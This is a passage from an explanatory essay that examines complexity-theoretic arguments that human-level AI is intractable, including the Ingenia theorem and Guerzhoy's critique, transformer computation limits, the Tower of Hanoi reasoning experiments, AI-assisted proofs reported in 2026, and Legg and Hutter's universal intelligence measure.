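The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Each example is a string of *n* binary digits with a label, 0 or 1. The solver can draw as many examples as it needs. It knows that one of two cases holds for a given size limit *k*, and must determine which. In the perfect case, some efficient program of at most *k* digits predicts every label correctly. In the chance case, no program of at most *k* digits, however slow, is right more often than 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^*c*), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1/2 and the strings have 10,000 digits, the advantage over coin-flipping is less than one part in 10³⁰.

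Although the two cases are far apart, they are not easy to distinguish, because a solver may fail to find a good program even when one exists. Hirahara (2022) used a randomized reduction to prove, in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, that the problem is NP-hard.

Now suppose someone had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set *K* equal to *k*.
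2. Run the learning method, and test the resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the most accurate program.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats a coin flip, and "chance" if it doesn't.

In the perfect case a good program exists, so the learning method will sometimes find one that beats a coin flip, but in the chance case no such program exists. Suppose the method succeeds once in every 100 runs, and a successful program is right 51% of the time. The probability that 500 runs all fail is below 1%, and a million fresh examples easily distinguish 51% from 50%. The procedure takes polynomial time, so a fast learner would give a fast solution to an NP-hard problem. No such learner exists unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly, which few theorists believe. The paper calls this result the Ingenia theorem.

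This reduction runs in the right direction because it turns a hard problem into the learning task. But as with the airline example, it shows only that the task is hard on the instances the reduction produces.

### What the authors conclude about existing AI

Every AI system in use came from a training method that finished in a feasible time. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that no such method can have solved AI-by-Learning, so these systems don't approximate human behaviour. They call the systems "decoys", which seem human-like in casual use but go wrong in exponentially many situations. They expect rigorous tests to reveal these errors, and advise anyone who finds an AI very human-like to test it harder.

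They apply the conclusion to single abilities too, such as language and reasoning, because people can use each of these in an unlimited range of situations. They argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because if making the pieces and joining them were both tractable, making the whole would be too. They also reject the claim that AGI is inevitable, arguing that a search can be certain to succeed only if there is a feasible way to conduct it.

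Van Rooij went further than the paper in a press release, which ScienceBlog reprinted as *Team claims human-level AI is impossible*. She called AGI "impossible" and pursuing it "a fool's errand". The paper accepts that human-like AI is possible in principle and denies only that anyone can feasibly build it.

The theorem shows that every fast learning method fails on at least one distribution. The paper's conclusion that existing systems are decoys requires every fast method to fail on the particular distribution that describes human behaviour, which the theorem doesn't show.

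### Human behaviour or any behaviour at all

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy disputes this step in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). He points out that *D* describes what people do when the problem is introduced, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can draw samples in polynomial time. The examples from Perfect-vs-Chance have no connection with people, so a method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on them. The procedure above would then give wrong answers to Perfect-vs-Chance, without any contradiction.

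The proof does work if the learning method has to succeed on every such distribution, as the paper's appendix requires. But then the theorem is about learning any efficiently computable function from examples. Researchers have long accepted that some of these functions are unlearnable, a point for which Guerzhoy cites 1984 work by Leslie Valiant.

To show that the proof has gone wrong somewhere, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. Nothing in the proof depends on people, so the same steps would show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable. Yet a neural network learned to classify them in 2012. Its first choice among the 1,000 categories in the ImageNet competition was right more than half the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

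A defender could answer that ImageNet is only one collection of limited size, and that classifying images may still be intractable in general. Guerzhoy therefore adds a task that is clearly tractable. The learner has to tell images with an average brightness above 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, from darker ones. It can average the pixels and find the cutoff from examples, however large the images are. The same substitution would "prove" that this task is intractable too.

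### Why a hard problem can have easy instances

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logical formula hard to solve because satisfiability is NP-complete. If every clause in the formula mentions at most two variables, the problem is 2-SAT, which a computer can solve quickly. Suppose one clause is "A or B". If the solver makes A false, B has to be true, which may force the value of a third variable, and so on. If this chain leads to a contradiction, the solver tries making A true instead, and if that also fails, the formula has no solution. If the chain ends without a contradiction, the solver can keep those values for good, because every clause they affect is already true. With three variables in a clause, making one of them false still leaves a choice between the other two, and the number of combinations to try can grow exponentially.

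Human behaviour is also highly structured. Chess players' moves follow the rules of chess, people's sentences mostly follow a grammar, and the scenes they respond to have the regularities of natural images. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody has proved this structure makes human behaviour learnable, but van Rooij and colleagues have not proved that human behaviour is unlearnable despite it.

In the perfect case in Hirahara's proof, by contrast, each label depends on a fixed set of positions in the string, and the label is 1 if an odd number of those positions contain a 1. Each example supplies one equation, so a suitable set of positions can be found with Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations. Hirahara points out that finding a rule that fits the data is therefore easy. The hard part is determining whether a short enough program can express the rule.

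The hardness therefore depends on a very tight size limit. Writing down a set of positions takes about *n* digits, one per position to mark it as in or out. If the limit were slightly above *n*, elimination would solve the problem. It would find a rule that fits in the perfect case and fail in the chance case, where no program of that length can fit the data. So in Hirahara's hard instances, the program can be no longer than roughly the description of a single situation. Real AI systems are far larger than their inputs. The 2012 ImageNet network, which van Rooij and colleagues cite as an example of a large model, had tens of millions of parameters and took in about 150,000 numbers per image.

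If modern cryptography is secure, some data would remain unlearnable even without a size limit, because labels that come from a good cipher with a secret key look random to anyone without the key. But nobody has proved that learning without a size limit is NP-hard, and Hirahara explains that such a proof would also rule out Heuristica, Impagliazzo's imagined world in which NP problems are easy on average. It is therefore very plausible that some functions can't be learned, but neither argument for this is about human behaviour.

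### What a repaired proof would need

A repair would first need a mathematical definition of "human-like", because nobody can prove that a hard problem reduces to learning human behaviour without specifying what that behaviour is. One possible approach is to argue that human behaviour is so varied that its distribution is almost arbitrary. Guerzhoy says that a proof of this would be very interesting, but the paper doesn't contain one. According to him, the paper and van Rooij herself treat the restriction of *D* to distributions a computer can sample as significant. This restriction excludes too little, since it still allows people who speak in ungrammatical strings, or who respond to everything they see with its cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody knows how to reverse.

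Another approach is to find some part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. People can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, so the data may include the results of arbitrary computations. But it is hard to choose this part fairly. Including the intermediate steps on the paper may make learning much easier, while leaving them out may make the task unnatural. For example, someone can encrypt a message with a one-time pad, a list of random digits used once and kept secret. No learner could predict the encrypted message without seeing the pad, but no person could either, so this failure doesn't make a machine less human-like. It is also unclear whether people carry out arbitrary algorithms at all. They may use only known algorithms or close variants, and the training data could include programs for those.

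The repaired proof would also have to account for *inductive bias*, the assumptions that make a learning method favour some patterns over others. The No Free Lunch theorem implies that no learning method is better than the rest across all possible problems, but a method can be much better on the problems that actually arise. If the brightness task uses grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images. Almost none will appear twice, so a learner that treats every image as unrelated to the others can only guess at new ones. But a learner that assumes the label depends on average brightness needs to find just one cutoff. If the images vary widely in brightness, a few hundred examples should be enough to classify about 99% of new images correctly.

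The 2012 ImageNet network had a useful bias of this kind because it was convolutional. A convolutional network checks every part of an image for the same small patterns, so it doesn't have to learn to detect edges separately in each part. Guerzhoy concedes that people may never discover suitable biases for learning general intelligence, but he says no one has proved that they won't.

Such a proof would be difficult for human behaviour specifically, because the paper's assumptions guarantee that a good enough program exists. A "learning method" that ignored the data and printed that program would succeed at once. Nobody knows how to write this method, but it exists, so no theorem can show that every possible method fails on human behaviour specifically. A useful theorem would have to specify what developers don't know and show that finding it out takes too long.

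### Whether the idealisations give a lower bound

Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that they made Dr Ingenia's task easier than any real developer's, so if it is intractable, the real one must be too. They describe their result as a reliable lower bound on the real task's difficulty. This reasoning is sound when every change makes the task easier, as clean data, unlimited choice of method and a low standard of success do.

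Requiring the method to work for any samplable distribution can make the task much harder. Suppose a language student has a perfect teacher and needs to do only slightly better than guessing, but must be ready to learn any conceivable code instead of Norwegian. The student's failure on some cipher would not show that Norwegian is hard. As Guerzhoy notes, a lower bound would require proof that learning from an arbitrary distribution is never harder than learning from human data. This defence fails because the paper contains no such proof.

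### How the authors have used the theorem since

Guerzhoy's criticism appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest wrote *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* after he first posted the criticism, but they neither cite nor answer it there. They still treat the theorem as established and write that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI".

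Even if the theorem applies to people, it can't support comparing the search with the life of the sun, because NP-hardness gives no running time for any particular input size. That comparison would require knowing how long the relevant situations are and how many steps the best method takes on them.

In a footnote, van Rooij and Guest allow that AI systems may predict or mimic people on well-circumscribed tasks, but not across all domains. This narrower claim fits the evidence better than a blanket denial, but the distinction doesn't follow from the theorem. The proof is the same whether *D* stands for all human behaviour or for one narrow task, so it can't explain why learning would succeed on the narrow task but fail on human behaviour as a whole.

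They also argue that cognitive science can't be automated, a claim that Radboud University repeats in its news item about the article. They rely partly on an earlier theorem by some of the same researchers. In *How hard is cognitive science?*, Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021) imagined a scientist, Dr Conjectura, who has an error-free list of situations and behaviours and must find an explanation, at most *K* symbols long, that fits every entry. They proved that this task is intractable in general, although checking a proposed explanation is easy. Without a limit on the explanation's length, the task is uncomputable.

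Rich and colleagues reasonably concluded that no fixed procedure can find good explanations for every possible set of data. But they also assumed that human scientists are limited to tractable computation, so the theorem applies to people as much as to machines. Van Rooij and Guest accept this, and say that scientists can still make progress by proposing theories, often wrong ones, and analysing them carefully. The theorem doesn't rule out a machine doing the same.

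### The older argument that designing a mind is a search

An informal version of the argument had already circulated in online debates about AI risk. It treats designing a mind as an optimisation problem in which the goal is to find the program of a given length with the highest intelligence score. Each extra binary digit doubles the number of candidates, and the search resembles NP-complete problems. The argument also uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that uses every program that could have produced the data. Even with each program limited to *T* steps, running them all takes about *T* × 2^*T* steps. The proposed conclusion was that people could not design a human-level mind from scratch and would have to copy parts of the brain.

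Evolution is an obvious counterexample, since it produced human minds without a designer. The argument's proponent answered that this was extraordinarily lucky. In a large enough universe, even a very improbable event happens somewhere, and observers can exist only where minds have evolved.

Guerzhoy (2026) similarly argues in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that anyone who thinks a physical process can't tractably produce human-level language has to believe either that P equals NP or that something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds the first easier to accept. But evolution may instead have faced an easy instance of a hard problem, or one just small enough to solve in four billion years. Engineers may manage it too if the instance was easy, but they would need a much better method than evolution's if it took most of those four billion years. We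 can't tell from complexity theory which is true.

Critics also pointed out that a program only has to match people, not be the most intelligent one of a given length, so an approximate solution would be enough. The proponent largely agreed, but still thought that a hardness proof would make AGI less likely. Others asked why the argument didn't rule out chess programs and image recognition. The proponent replied that narrow systems don't need all-purpose pattern-finding, and named proving theorems as something they failed at, though AI systems have since become very good at it.

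Biology also gives some evidence against extreme luck. Octopuses, dolphins and some birds are clever but not closely related to humans, so only a narrow stretch of evolution could have required a freak event. However much luck the first human brain required, a few tens of thousands of genes now build a working one in nearly every child. Engineers can study that process, as the proponent accepted.

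### Checking the next impossibility proof

A reader who meets another proof that some form of AI can't be learned can begin with these questions:

1. Which distribution does the proof cover? Replace "human behaviour" with something easy to learn, such as the brightness of images. If every step still works, the proof isn't about human behaviour.
2. Which learner does it rule out? It may apply only to a method that has to handle every possible distribution, or to programs much smaller than real AI systems. Check whether it also covers methods whose inductive bias suits the data.
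3. Which standard of success does it use, and at what input size? As with any hardness claim, check whether people meet that standard and whether the result covers inputs of realistic size.

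## Comparing hardness claims with what models have done

Some hardness arguments lead to testable predictions, two of which directly concern present AI. One is that language models, and the agents built from them, must fail at tasks above a certain complexity. The other is that AI will not make mathematical proofs much easier to find.

### What a language model can compute before it answers

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Most leading models are transformers, which choose each new token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer combines information from different places in the text. A longer text adds work to every layer but doesn't add layers, so the number of calculations that can build on one another stays the same.

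Suppose five different cups stand in a row, and a model reads a list of swaps and has to give the final order. A person could go through the list one swap at a time, but merging neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on, takes only 10 rounds for about 1,000 swaps and 20 for about a million. The number of rounds still grows with the list, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Theorists therefore expect that no transformer can give the right answer immediately for lists of every length.

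The limit changes if the model can write intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so later calculations can build on earlier ones. In the cups example, the model can write down the new order after every swap. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps for an input of length *n*.

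| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a small class inside P |
| About log *n* | At most the problems that need memory proportional to log *n* |
| About *n* | Every task that needs only a fixed amount of memory, such as following the cups |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve if each gate can count how many of its inputs are 1 and compare the count with a threshold. The proof of the last row has two parts. First, a transformer can imitate one step of a simple computer with each token, so it can run any polynomial-time algorithm by writing polynomially many tokens. Second, an ordinary computer can reproduce *t* tokens of a transformer's output on an input of length *n* in roughly *t*² + *n*² steps, so writing polynomially many tokens can't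 take a transformer beyond P. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives a related result for transformers that store numbers with limited precision.

These theorems concern idealised transformers, and they prove that suitable weights exist but not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps may be impractical. Still, under these theorems, a model that can write at length has the same kind of limit as any other efficient program.

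Tools reduce how much a model has to write, because it can write a short program and let a computer do the long calculation. An external memory can also help. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), models trained on graphs with at most 10 nodes used a memory tool to solve the same kind of problem on graphs with 1,000 nodes. Those models were not transformers, so the result is evidence that the tool helps, but not evidence about today's leading systems.

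### Whether the limit applies to agents

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue that the limit on a transformer's computation also limits agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. For a prompt of *N* tokens, each represented by *d* numbers, the model's main calculation takes about *N*² × *d* operations. They ran a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and found that it did exactly 109,243,372,873 operations for any prompt of 17 tokens. Their theorem is that if a prompt contains a task of size *n* that takes *n*³ steps or more, where *n* is less than *N*, a model or agent "will unavoidably hallucinate".

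Nothing can complete a task in fewer steps than the task requires. But the theorem treats *N*² × *d* operations as the limit for a whole answer, when that is roughly the number needed to choose one token. A model that writes 10,000 tokens does that computation 10,000 times. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a suitable transformer can run an *n*³-step algorithm by writing about *n*³ tokens, so the theorem is false for models that may write enough before answering.

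The Sikkas doubt that reasoning tokens help, partly because the operation that produces each token is no more powerful than before. But a processor also does a limited amount of work in each clock cycle, and it runs long programs by using many cycles. Their stronger argument is that models can't write enough tokens for many complex tasks. Whether that is true depends on the size of the task and the number of tokens allowed, so the argument doesn't establish a limit for every task that takes *n*³ steps.

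One of their examples, multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices by the school method, is within the limit set by their own formula. The method needs about *n*³ operations. A prompt that lists both matrices contains at least 2*n*² numbers, so the formula allows at least 4*n*⁴ × *d* operations.

They also argue that one agent can't reliably check another's work on such tasks, because checking would take at least as long as the task. Matrix multiplication is a counterexample to this too. Suppose an agent reports that *A* times *B* is *C*. A checker can choose a random list *x* of zeros and ones, multiply it by *B* and then by *A*, and compare the result with *C* times *x*. This takes about 3*n*² multiplications. If *C* is wrong, each random list reveals the error with probability at least one half, so the chance that 20 lists all fail to reveal it is less than one in a million. Rūsiņš Freivalds published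 this method in 1977.

The paper's other example of checking is confirming that a 20-city tour is the shortest by comparing it with about 10¹⁷ others. That figure assumes that the search uses no bounds or heuristics. An agent with access to a computer could instead run the Held–Karp method and have the answer in under a second.

The Sikkas accept that several language models working together can do more than a single model can. In doing so, they give up most of their claim about agents, since an agent can call a model many times and use other software.

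### The puzzle experiments

The Sikkas cite an experiment by researchers at Apple as support. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that they could make gradually harder:

- Tower of Hanoi, with more discs.
- Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers on a line have to swap sides.
- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present.
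- Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens, and the researchers took 25 samples from each model at each size. The models had no tools, and a simulator checked every move.

Ordinary models did as well as or better than reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, and reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones. On the hardest, both kinds scored close to zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs, which take 127 and 255 moves. As puzzles neared the difficulty where accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help much.

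Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the experiment did not separate reasoning from the ability to write long answers. At 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for about 12 discs, and some models stopped early and wrote that this was to keep the answer short. The River Crossing tests also included unsolvable puzzles, with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and counted every answer to them as a failure. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials.

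Shojaee and colleagues then removed the tests with more than 12 discs and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They replied that the models had failed well before reaching any output limit. With eight discs, for example, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a retest with up to eight discs in which no model reached its output limit. Lawsen was right about the largest puzzles, but the output limit doesn't explain the first collapse in accuracy.

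A better explanation for models' failures on Tower of Hanoi is that small errors compound. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, it gets all *L* moves right with probability *p*^*L*, and each added disc roughly doubles *L*.

| Discs | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
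| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 2% | 66% |

A model with 99% accuracy per move would seem fairly competent with five discs and hopeless with ten, even though its accuracy per move was the same. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by giving models a simple rule for choosing each disc. The model writes the move number in binary and finds the last 1, whose position from the right shows which disc to move, counting from the smallest. Move 12 is 1100, so the model moves the third-smallest disc. Accuracy still collapsed on long answers, and the results fitted a curve for accumulating random errors.

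A constant error rate would not explain why, in Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve. The model also solved the puzzle with five discs almost every time but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few River Crossing examples. They caution that how hard a puzzle is for a model may not match the puzzle's computational complexity, which is a good reason not to treat these failures as evidence of a complexity limit. Tower of Hanoi has long solutions, but choosing the next move is easy.

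The researchers excluded tools because they wanted to study the models' own reasoning, and compared this to a maths exam in which students must integrate by hand. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a test of what an AI system can accomplish should include the tools it will have.

### How newer models do on the puzzles

Later models can carry out much longer sequences without help. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many steps of a simple task a model could complete in one response. GPT-5 completed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

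Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy again collapsed on harder puzzles, often falling by more than 50% once a puzzle passed a certain size. The researchers argue that genuine algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually, so a sudden fall suggests pattern matching. But they also give the formula *p*^*L* for Tower of Hanoi, which they note leads to a sharp collapse. A system that follows the right algorithm but makes occasional mistakes would therefore also fail suddenly, so the shape of the curve can't distinguish it from pattern matching.

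Splitting up the work can keep errors from accumulating. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. It used a separate model call for each step, discarded answers that showed signs of trouble, and repeated the call until one answer was *k* votes ahead of the others. If there are only two possible answers and each vote is right with independent probability *p*, the right one wins with this probability:

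1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

If the model is right 99% of the time on each step and an answer needs a lead of four votes to win, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million steps. The chance of getting through all the moves without an error is then about 99%. But if the model is right only 40% of the time on some step, requiring a larger lead lowers the right answer's chance of winning, from 23% with a lead of three to less than 2% with a lead of ten.

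Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps of this kind in Checker Jumping. Most moves caused almost no errors, but GPT-5.2 got a few wrong more than half the time when there were 15 checkers of each colour. They had the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, and combined plans that started from neighbouring positions. GPT-5.2 then solved every puzzle with 13 to 16 checkers of each colour, and 80% of those with 17, which take 323 moves. In the Apple experiment, models' accuracy had already collapsed on puzzles that take 24 moves. The comparison isn't exact, because Pushkin and Abbé gave the model the winning strategy and called it many times, though it had no tools. Different models struggled with largely different steps, so the difficulty came from the particular models rather than from the puzzle.

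### The argument that proofs will stay hard to find

Mathematics is a harder test, because a model can't solve a famous open problem by carefully following a known algorithm. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, argued that theorems about computation still give us reason to expect little from AI here. Their argument has four premises:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics.
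2. The computational complexity of deciding which statements are provable accurately measures how difficult this is.
3. That complexity is very high.
4. No computer that people can build and use can decide arbitrary instances of a problem this complex.

They conclude that AI will not substantially reduce the difficulty of finding proofs.

The third premise has strong support. Provability is undecidable in the standard axiom systems for mathematics, and it can be extremely hard to decide even in weak systems, such as one that describes whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that any algorithm for deciding this system's sentences of length *n* needs more than 2^(2^(*cn*)) steps on some of them, where *c* is a fixed positive number and *n* is large enough. If *c* were 0.1, this bound would be 2⁶⁴ steps for 60 symbols and 2¹²⁸ for 70.

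Dean and Naibo knew that computers had already settled some open questions. In 1996 a program solved the Robbins problem in algebra with a 13-line derivation that took eight days to find. In 2016 another program proved that if every whole number from 1 to 7,825 is coloured red or blue, at least one Pythagorean triple (a set of three numbers such as 3, 4 and 5) will be all one colour. The proof took up 200 terabytes. More recently, a language model helped find a set of 512 points with no three in arithmetic progression, in a space where the largest such set previously known had 496.

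Dean and Naibo considered all three to be refined brute force, applied to statements that a search can confirm. A computer can confirm that an object with some property exists by finding one. Searching can't prove that every number has a property, because there are infinitely many cases to check, though it can find an exception. They put the Riemann hypothesis in this harder group. They accepted that automated methods might one day settle a famous problem, but thought this "may still be a long way off".

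### What AI proved in 2026

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). The conjecture is about how the maximum number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart in a plane grows as the number of points increases. No single arrangement could refute it, so the model had to find a construction that works for larger and larger numbers of points.

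According to the Jacobian conjecture, any polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere can be reversed by another polynomial map. By July 2026 Anthropic's model Fable had helped to find a counterexample in three dimensions, which also disproves the conjecture in all higher dimensions. Anyone can check such a counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. Dean and Naibo thought a search could settle this kind of statement, but Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that brute force was highly unlikely to have found this counterexample.

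The Riemann hypothesis is the clearest test, because Dean and Naibo had named it. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias published an equivalent statement about whole numbers. For any *n*, let *H* be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. The hypothesis is true exactly when the divisors of every *n* add up to at most *H* + *e*^*H* × ln *H*. For 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the limit is about 28.32. A computer could test one number after another forever without proving the hypothesis.

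Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and computer checks by Michael Rubinstein, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirmed that version too.

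Dean and Naibo concluded that applying AI would not make proofs substantially easier to find, a forecast that was wrong within about two years. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge guided the approach, so Claude didn't work alone, but its help still made it substantially easier to find a proof for a problem that had been open for 167 years.

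### Why general hardness says little about particular theorems

The theorems about provability are still true, so the mistake is in the second premise. The complexity of deciding every possible statement doesn't measure how hard it is to settle the ones mathematicians choose to work on. Logicians prove that provability is undecidable by constructing statements that encode the behaviour of arbitrary computer programs. Mathematicians mostly study statements that come from existing theories, and they can use those theories to look for a proof.

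Dean and Naibo recognised this problem and compared it to testing whether a number is prime, which is easier for numbers of the form 2^*m* − 1 because a special method exists for them. They wrote that "naturally occurring" questions might be easier or harder than typical ones, and that nobody had a systematic account of which. Without such an account, the second premise was an assumption, and the 2026 results are strong evidence against it.

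Even if the argument were sound, it would limit people as much as machines, as Dean and Naibo themselves accept.

Mathematics still can't run out of open questions, because no program can settle every statement and mathematicians can always ask harder ones. But AI could make much of mathematics easier without settling every question.

General hardness is also a poor guide to what models can do because computers can check proofs quickly. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of writing a correct proof of some lemma, a smaller result needed for a larger proof. In 5,000 independent attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. A mathematician would have to search through thousands of wrong proofs to find about five correct ones, but the proof checker Lean can discard the wrong ones automatically, so the model can build on a verified lemma.

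Proof checking also stops errors from accumulating as they did in Tower of Hanoi. A model that writes thousands of moves in one response may never notice an early mistake, whereas a proof checker rejects the faulty step so the model can try again. The checker can't confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, so people still have to read the definitions and the final theorem, which is far less work than reading 17 million lines.

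### Where mathematics does set limits

Some limits apply to every intelligence. For example, if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, nobody can use them to prove or refute the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. Even a cleverer mathematician would have to propose new axioms to settle it.

Matrix multiplication now has a definite limit too. The school method multiplies two *n* × *n* matrices in about *n*³ operations. Decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, and in November it released an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower one (Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026).

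For *n* = 10,000, *n*³ is a trillion, *n*^2.25 is a billion and *n*² is 100 million. Ignoring constant factors, the best possible method needs a thousandth of the school method's operations, and the additional tenfold saving that many had hoped for is impossible. No amount of intelligence can change the exponent, but the limit covers only the number of operations for large matrices in general, so engineers can still build faster chips or exploit matrices that consist mostly of zeros.

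Other limits come only from present methods. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and its *rank* is the largest number of suitably independent solutions it has in fractions. Finding 32 such solutions proves that a curve's rank is at least 32, so this is another problem where checking helps a search. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Whether ranks can grow without limit is still an open question. A longer list of record curves can't prove that they do, but no known theorem prevents an AI system from finding a proof.

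## Whether general means able to do every possible task

Nothing is generally intelligent in the widest sense of being able to do every possible task, because some tasks are impossible for any computer, such as determining for every program whether it will ever stop. A definition of general intelligence can still cover every task that a computer could generate if it scores average performance instead of requiring success every time.

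### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent acts, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, but a player who notices that the coins are biased may do better by changing the guess.

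To turn the description into a number, they add up the agent's expected rewards over all environments and give simple environments more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in *E*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far |
| μ | An environment: a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward |
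| *E* | All environments that a program can describe and whose rewards never total more than 1 |
| *V*(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment |
| *K*(μ) | The environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that describes it |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter's weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers and continues with 58. An environment's weight halves with each extra binary digit in its shortest description, so an environment that takes 10 digits to describe has a weight of about one thousandth, and one that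 takes 20 has a weight of about one millionth.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so a long string with a simple pattern has low complexity. A short program can print a trillion zeros with a loop, but the results of a trillion coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list.

No program can calculate this complexity for every string, so universal intelligence is uncomputable too. Suppose a program could. A second program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is above some number n. Writing a larger n adds only a few digits to the second program, so if n is large enough, the second program is shorter than n digits. It would then print a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction.

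Legg and Hutter meant their universal intelligence measure as a definition rather than a test. They suggested estimating it by trying an agent on a sample of randomly generated environments, and replacing Kolmogorov complexity (*K*) with a computable measure that also counts how long the program runs. Legg and Veness took up the problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and noted that building a practical test is not straightforward.

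### What the score rewards

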